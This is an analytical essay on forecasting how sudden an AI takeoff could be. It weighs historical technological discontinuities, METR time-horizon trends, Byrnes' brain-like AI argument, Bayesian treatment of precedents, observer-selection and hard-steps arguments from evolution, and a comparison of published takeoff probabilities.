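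Totals for the whole industry can mislead in the other direction. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Anthropic's rising share of the total would have made the total grow faster even if neither company had sped up.

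### Seven months and ten years

Mythos Preview's seven-month lead is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity, but that threshold comes from technologies that mostly improved slowly. AI's time horizons double every 3.6 months, and at that pace:

7 months ÷ 3.6 ≈ 1.9 doublings, or about a fourfold gain

120 months ÷ 3.6 ≈ 33 doublings, or about a ten-billion-fold gain

A model ten years of progress ahead of today's 27-hour horizon would complete tasks that take a person well over a hundred million working years. Even at the old doubling time of seven months, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 145,000 in that time. METR's record only goes back to 2019, so a ten-year jump would exceed all the progress AI has made on this measure so far.

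Nuclear weapons, one of the largest jumps in AI Impacts' survey, raised explosive power by about eleven doublings. At the current pace, AI's time horizon would take about three years and four months to double eleven times. If a new model made that jump overnight, it would still fall short of AI Impacts' threshold for even a moderate discontinuity.

Counting doublings instead of years would fix this problem, but two doublings in time horizon are not obviously comparable to two doublings in explosive power, and an index such as Epoch AI's has no natural doublings. Years of progress at least show how much warning people lose. Losing seven months could matter a great deal to a software company that needs a year to repair its products, although a seven-month jump would be negligible in the history of bridges. The absence of ten-year jumps in AI is therefore only weakly reassuring. For a trend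 this fast, it would be more informative to ask how far a new model falls outside the usual scatter around the trend line, and whether the people affected could have prepared in the time they had left.

A sustained increase in the pace of progress is different from a sudden jump. AI Impacts' method adapts to faster trends, so a sustained doubling of the pace would soon become the baseline and never count as a large discontinuity. METR's findings at Anthropic fit an early stage of an intelligence explosion better than they fit the abrupt break that the argument from past jumps predicts.

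### Could a different kind of AI break the pattern?

Almost all of this evidence comes from large language models. In *Foom and Doom* (2025), Byrnes argues that superintelligence will come from a different kind of AI, whose learning resembles the human brain's, rather than from language models. If he is right, the smooth progress of language models is a poor guide to how suddenly superintelligence will arrive.

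He expects that getting from the first impressive brain-like system to superintelligence will take very little further research, perhaps between zero and 30 person-years. The scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years. Thirty person-years is a month's work for 360 people, if they can divide it perfectly.

Byrnes thinks the brain relies on a fairly simple core method of learning, since billions of people with much the same brain design can each master whatever skill they need. He also thinks language models became useful early because they imitate what people write. A brain-like system would have to work its way up to human understanding, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games without studying human play. Most of the research would therefore come before the system could do anything useful that existing AI couldn't. After that, researchers who got stuck could consult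 some 100,000 papers on how the brain works. Byrnes concedes that hugely profitable breakthroughs rarely go unnoticed for years, but he gives wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably nuclear chain reactions as exceptions.

In a reply beneath the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that developers would first build an inefficient version of the new system, run it on huge amounts of hardware and combine it with language models, so its effects would be part of the existing trend. He expected somebody to use a far larger cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. He also pointed out that a simple method can take a long time to perfect. For example, someone could explain the core of a modern language model in about 30 pages, but developing it took years.

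Byrnes and Greenblatt both used the game of Go as an example. During a single training run, AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human to better than the best in about 25 hours. Over the history of the field, however, programs took years to pass through the human range. Greenblatt estimated that going from a skilled player to one far beyond any human would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power. If computing power grew tenfold a year, that increase would take between one and a half and two and a half years. It could be much quicker if developers already had the hardware and lacked only the right method, which is the case Byrnes has in mind.

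Another commenter argued that since each step in the brain's evolution had to be useful on its own, a brain-like AI should also become useful in stages. The commenter imagined about twenty separate innovations, the first few of which might produce an AI that was general but slow, expensive or no cleverer than an unskilled worker. The commenter admitted that one of the twenty could still supply most of the value. A third reader replied that the order matters. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but somebody who copied a modern engine piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place. AI researchers who copy the brain could also have nothing that works until the end, even though every stage in the brain's evolution worked.

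Byrnes accepted that a brain-like system might work badly before it worked well, but he argued that the bad versions would do nothing that language models couldn't already do, so they would attract little notice. He also doubted that imitation would help. He thought that a module installed in a person's brain to make her repeat whatever she had heard in the same situation would hinder her understanding. Greenblatt replied that people do learn from one another's behaviour, and that developers only needed to find some way of using human data, even if the brain works differently.

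We can't use the record to date to decide between the two views, because both predict that language models will improve fairly smoothly until something replaces them. But their progress does affect the size of the jump Byrnes predicts. He measures the remaining research from the moment a new system does something impressive that language models can't. As language models improve, a new system must be more capable to reach that point, which leaves a smaller jump from there to superintelligence.

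## How far should these precedents move a forecast?

Even a forecaster who has settled on the right precedents has to decide how much weight to give them. Bayes' rule supplies the arithmetic. The forecaster starts from a prior, the probability they gave an outcome before considering the evidence, and writes it as odds. A probability of 10%, for example, is odds of 1 to 9. They then multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the outcome will happen than if it won't:

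new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The summary report *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) weighs analogies for AI using claims about human evolution, the human brain, human culture, machine learning and the longer history of AI. For each claim, it separates the probability that the claim is true from the strength of its connection to AI. For example, biologists may be able to establish whether hominin intelligence rose quickly, but we would still need to judge how much a quick rise tells us about machines. According to the report, people can often be much more certain of such claims than of their relevance.

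It combined the claims in a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies their likelihood ratios. "Naive" refers to the assumption that the claims are independent once we know which hypothesis is true.

In the project's model, the analogies affect the chance of a discontinuity only indirectly, through whether intelligence is easy to improve near the human level. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* assumes that if improvement is hard, human-level AI probably needs more breakthroughs, each covering less of the distance. Because the link is indirect, the analogies are weaker evidence about a discontinuity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a discontinuity has a 15% chance if improvement is easy and a 5% chance if it is hard. If both cases are equally likely, the overall chance is 10%. If history then raises the probability of easy improvement from 50% to 60%, the overall chance rises only to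 11%.

### A worked example

A simpler calculation links a past event directly to AI, which gives precedents more influence. All its inputs are invented.

A forecaster might give a jump in AI a 10% chance, then learn that a past event was a jump. If AI won't jump, the past event had a 20% chance of being a jump. If AI will jump, that chance depends on whether the past event is relevant, meaning that the same rule governs both. It was 60% if the event is relevant and 20% if it isn't. There is only a one-in-four chance that the event is relevant.

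chance of the past jump if AI will jump = 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%

likelihood ratio = 30% ÷ 20% = 1.5

new odds = 1/9 × 1.5 = 1/6, or a probability of about 14%

Five independent cases of this kind would multiply the odds by 1.5 five times, or about 7.6 in total, and raise the forecast to about 46%. The result depends heavily on relevance:

| Chance that each case is relevant | Likelihood ratio per case | Forecast after one case | Forecast after five independent cases |
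|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 1.2 | 12% | 22% |
| 25% | 1.5 | 14% | 46% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 18% | 78% |
| 100% | 3.0 | 25% | 96% |

These figures assume that the past jumps really happened. With the same inputs, learning that an event had *not* been a jump would lower the forecast from 10% to about 9%. If historians gave the jump a 60% chance of being real, the forecast should be a weighted average of 14% and 9%, or about 12%. The calculation should also include the gradual growth of hominin brains, which counts slightly against a jump.

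### When five cases are really one

Multiplying by 1.5 five times is correct only if each case adds new evidence. Suppose all five jumps had one cause, so that any one of them made the other four certain. The last four would then add no evidence, and the forecast would stay at about 14%.

Some of the usual precedents may be related. The project's classifier separates claims about human evolution from claims about the human brain, but both concern the same lineage. Two older precedents, complex cells and animals, may also share a cause. Mills and colleagues propose that Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for several of the steps that led to humans, and that each step became possible when conditions changed. If rising oxygen made both complex cells and animals possible, the timing of those two events is better evidence about the atmosphere than about how designs improve.

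Dependence can also make the evidence stronger. Suppose the five jumps had separate causes, but a single fact about intelligence determined whether all of them were relevant to AI. There would be a one-in-four chance that all five were relevant and a three-in-four chance that none was:

likelihood ratio = 0.25 × 3^5 + 0.75 = 61.5

The forecast would then rise to 87%, because five separate jumps would be very unlikely unless some common rule produced them. But this increase is justified only if the forecaster chose the five events without knowing that they were jumps. If someone went looking for jumps, finding five would not be surprising even without a common rule.

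### Famous jumps and forgotten improvements

Events usually become famous because they had large effects, and few people make lists of gradual improvements. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that history contains 1,000 innovations, and that either 5% or 15% of them were jumps. Someone who lists the five most dramatic innovations will find five jumps in either case, so we can't use the list to tell which percentage is right. We could use a random sample of 100 innovations, because it would contain about five jumps in the first case and about fifteen in the second.

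A search for jumps therefore counts as one piece of evidence, however many it finds. If the search was one and a half times as likely to succeed in a world where AI will jump as in one where it won't, a 10% forecast rises to 14%. If it would have succeeded in either world, the forecast should stay at 10%. This selection bias directly affects the evidence on suddenness and any list of great leaps chosen because they are famous. AI Impacts' survey of technology has a milder form of it, because it also reported trends without jumps.

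Extinction can also make past innovations look more difficult and more sudden than they were. Mills and colleagues describe work by the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij on innovations that evolved repeatedly, such as a tooth on the shells of some predatory snails. Among the groups that had acquired such an innovation fairly recently and had a fossil record, between half and three-quarters contained five or fewer species. Groups that small can easily die out and leave no trace, so an ancient innovation that arose several times may look unique, and therefore very difficult. Extinction also widens the gaps between survivors, which can make the change from one to another look more sudden.

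A successful species may also prevent others from repeating its innovation. Humans may have done this by taking over the niche for intelligent toolmakers and perhaps driving other hominins to extinction. In that case, the lack of a second technological species is poor evidence that intelligence rarely evolves.

### Intelligence seen from where it evolved

A subtler bias arises because only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence evolved. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares two possibilities. In one, a smooth path leads from simple nervous systems to human-level intelligence, and most planets with life follow it. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence. In both cases, every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. So, on one common way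 of reasoning about observers, the fact that evolution produced us can't by itself show that intelligence evolves easily.

Under that approach, the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were picked at random from all observers of some relevant kind. Under the rival self-indication assumption, our existence also favours theories on which more observers exist. This would make the smooth path 10^1000 times more probable than it seemed before, enough to overwhelm almost any biological evidence. It would also make an infinite universe practically certain if we gave it any chance to begin with, which many people find hard to accept.

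Shulman and Bostrom look for evidence that this bias doesn't affect. Our existence required our own ancestors to become intelligent, but it didn't require octopuses to. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems and learned to use tools. Crows and elephants also became capable independently. Evolving that much intelligence from a simple nervous system is therefore probably not extraordinarily difficult. However, the shared ancestor could still have had some rare, lucky trait, and evolution might not be able to extend an octopus's brain to human level.

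### Hard steps and lucky planets

The timing of evolution is another clue. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared after a large part of the Sun's lifetime had passed. He saw no reason why the time intelligence takes to evolve should be similar to the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should probably have appeared earlier. He concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet has, and that observers exist only on the few planets where, by luck, it evolved in time. On this view, evolution had to pass one or more "hard steps", each of which takes longer on average than a planet stays habitable.

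Shulman and Bostrom explain the consequences with an example from Hanson. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The easiest takes a hundredth of an hour on average and the hardest takes 100 hours. Almost everyone fails, but among those who succeed, the three hardest locks take about the same time, typically a quarter to a third of an hour each. That would still be true if one of them took a million years on average. A lock that hard is about equally likely to open in any minute of the hour, so people who succeed can infer little from their times about how lucky they were.

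If evolution worked like this, its hard steps should be spread fairly evenly over Earth's habitable period. According to *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), *n* hard steps should on average be complete after a share n ÷ (n + 1) of the available time. With four steps, that is 80%. Earth may have about 1.1 billion habitable years left out of 5.5 billion, so intelligence did arrive about 80% of the way through. The chance that *n* hard steps would all be finished by then, on a planet where they finish at all, is:

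0.8^n

This is 21% for seven steps, as Hanson calculated, and about two in ten billion for 100 steps. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that luck could not have sped up evolution uniformly over billions of years, because that would have required hundreds or thousands of hard steps.

Yudkowsky argues that hominins gained intelligence without steeply rising difficulty. If five hard steps were spread over 5.5 billion years, the last two would fall within six million years of each other only about 0.5% of the time, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. This weakens the objection that hominins only seem to have progressed quickly because we descend from an exceptionally lucky lineage.

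Yudkowsky goes further in his 2013 paper. He considers the time between *Australopithecus* and modern humans too short for a hard step, and even the roughly 50 million years since our mouse-like ancestors improbably short for one. That is reasonable if the step could begin only once those ancestors existed. But if it required one lucky change that could have occurred at any time over hundreds of millions of years, that change could have fallen within the hominin period by chance.

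Yudkowsky draws a warning from this, though with little confidence. If many self-improving AI systems all stall at the same point, somewhere below the general intelligence of a mouse, they may have reached evolution's hard step, and the first system to get past it might then improve quickly. He also notes that AI might be far better than a lizard at some things, such as finding large prime numbers, while lacking one vital ability that mice have.

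### The dispute over hard steps

Researchers disagree about whether hard steps exist. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, estimated how long each transition should take on average. They allowed averages between the time a bacterium takes to divide and ten billion billion years, and gave each tenfold range the same probability. They then adjusted for observers being able to see only successful histories.

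In a version with three transitions (life, complex cells and intelligence), the researchers started with a 27% probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence. Taking the dates of the transitions into account reduced that probability to 0.2%. The dates make very fast transitions implausible, but they fit an average wait of a hundred billion years about as well as a far longer one. The result therefore depends on how much probability the researchers initially gave to enormous waiting times. They report that capping these times at about 40 billion years would leave a 10% probability that such a planet has more than a one-in-ten chance of producing intelligence, though they consider so low a cap unrealistic.

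Kipping's *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) used a different model and reached a much weaker conclusion, favouring rare intelligence at odds of only 3 to 2. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved hard steps, but they reject Carter's premise that evolution and the planet's history are unrelated. If suitable conditions arrived late, humans may have evolved about as soon as they could have. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version in which two late transitions had to wait for enough oxygen. This made fast transitions more plausible, but the model still gave more than 60% probability that intelligence had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of arising.

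For a takeoff forecast, most of this dispute bears on difficulty rather than suddenness. A step is hard if it rarely happens, however much or little ability it adds. Observer selection could hide how long such a step usually takes without making the step look any bigger. Observer selection would matter for suddenness if human-level intelligence required one rare, large leap, because every civilisation would then find such a leap in its past. The timing evidence is consistent with a leap like this in the hominin lineage but can't show that one happened.

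### Published probabilities of a sudden takeoff

Forecasters have published many probabilities for something like a sudden takeoff, but those probabilities are for different events. In 2021 Christiano gave about a 30% chance of a fast takeoff, as defined by his test of world output, and perhaps a 10 to 20% chance of the more extreme scenarios that Yudkowsky expects.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, conducted in October, asked AI researchers what would happen once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. About 300 answered each question. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of that point. The median chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within those two years was 10%. Within thirty years, the medians were 80% and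 60%.

More recently, Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gave a 25% chance that AI would surpass the greatest human geniuses in most fields less than a year after it could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. It gave the same chance that, within two years of that point, AI could use its own laboratories and factories to produce a century's worth of technological progress in a year.

| Forecast | Event | Probability | Main basis |
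|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2021 | Output doubles in one year before doubling over four | About 30% | A view of how technology and investment develop |
| Sempere | AI has a large discontinuity | About 30% | The record of 50 technologies and AI Impacts' survey, adjusted upward |
| Shah | The same, around human-level AI | Perhaps 5% as a starting estimate | The same record, adjusted downward |
| AI Impacts' survey, 2023 | Technological progress speeds up about tenfold within two years of human-level AI | 20% (median) | Not stated |
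| The same survey | AI is vastly better than people at every profession within two years of human-level AI | 10% (median) | Not stated |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI surpasses top geniuses in most fields less than a year after it can do 90% of knowledge work | 25% | AI's own progress and possible self-improvement |

An intelligence explosion could produce all of the last three events without a discontinuity. How long a takeoff appears to last also depends on where it starts. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra points out that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean a milder version of it, which makes their takeoff look longer. She prefers to ask how many years of ordinary progress in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would happen each year once AI could do all the intellectual work in them. On the fast view she describes, physical technology changes little at first, then makes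 centuries of progress within months. On the slow view, the same transformation takes years because AI also has to automate the physical production of chips and other equipment.

Some published percentages measure something other than the probability of a takeoff. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave 23% for a "rapid" scenario by 2030. According to a discussion beneath *Introducing LEAP*, this means that the average expert expected 23% of the panellists to choose that scenario as the closest match to reality in 2030. The institute changed its report to say so after criticism.

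Most of these forecasts rely little on precedent. Christiano used history mainly to choose a test that only an unusually fast takeoff would fail. When someone pointed out AI Impacts' two apparent precedents from the early farming era, he accepted that he had been wrong to think there were none, but he doubted the figures and expected later revisions to soften them. He defended his 10 to 20% estimate by comparing it with the probabilities he gave to other strange futures, including one with no great acceleration. Astral Codex Ten relied on how quickly AI had gone from a child's level to an expert's in many fields, and on how soon programs that could beat professionals at chess and Go went on to beat everyone.

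Other forecasts start from a model of AI research. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that Davidson expects about three years between AI that can do 20% of jobs and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. His summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, estimates that training the AI that can do all jobs takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the AI that can do 20%. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, that increase would take four years, or less if AI sped up research along the way. The AI Futures Project's forecast also depends on how much AI speeds up research. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the forecast for fully automated coding about three to five years later, and much of the change came from a lower estimate of that speedup before coding is fully automated.

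Sempere and Shah relied most directly on historical frequencies, but their forecasts were still far apart because they disagreed about how AI differs from other technologies. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 would do little to narrow a gap like that. It would raise a forecast of 1% to 1.5%, or one of 50% to 60%. Raising a forecast from 1% to 28% would require nine independent cases of that strength, chosen without regard to whether they showed a jump.
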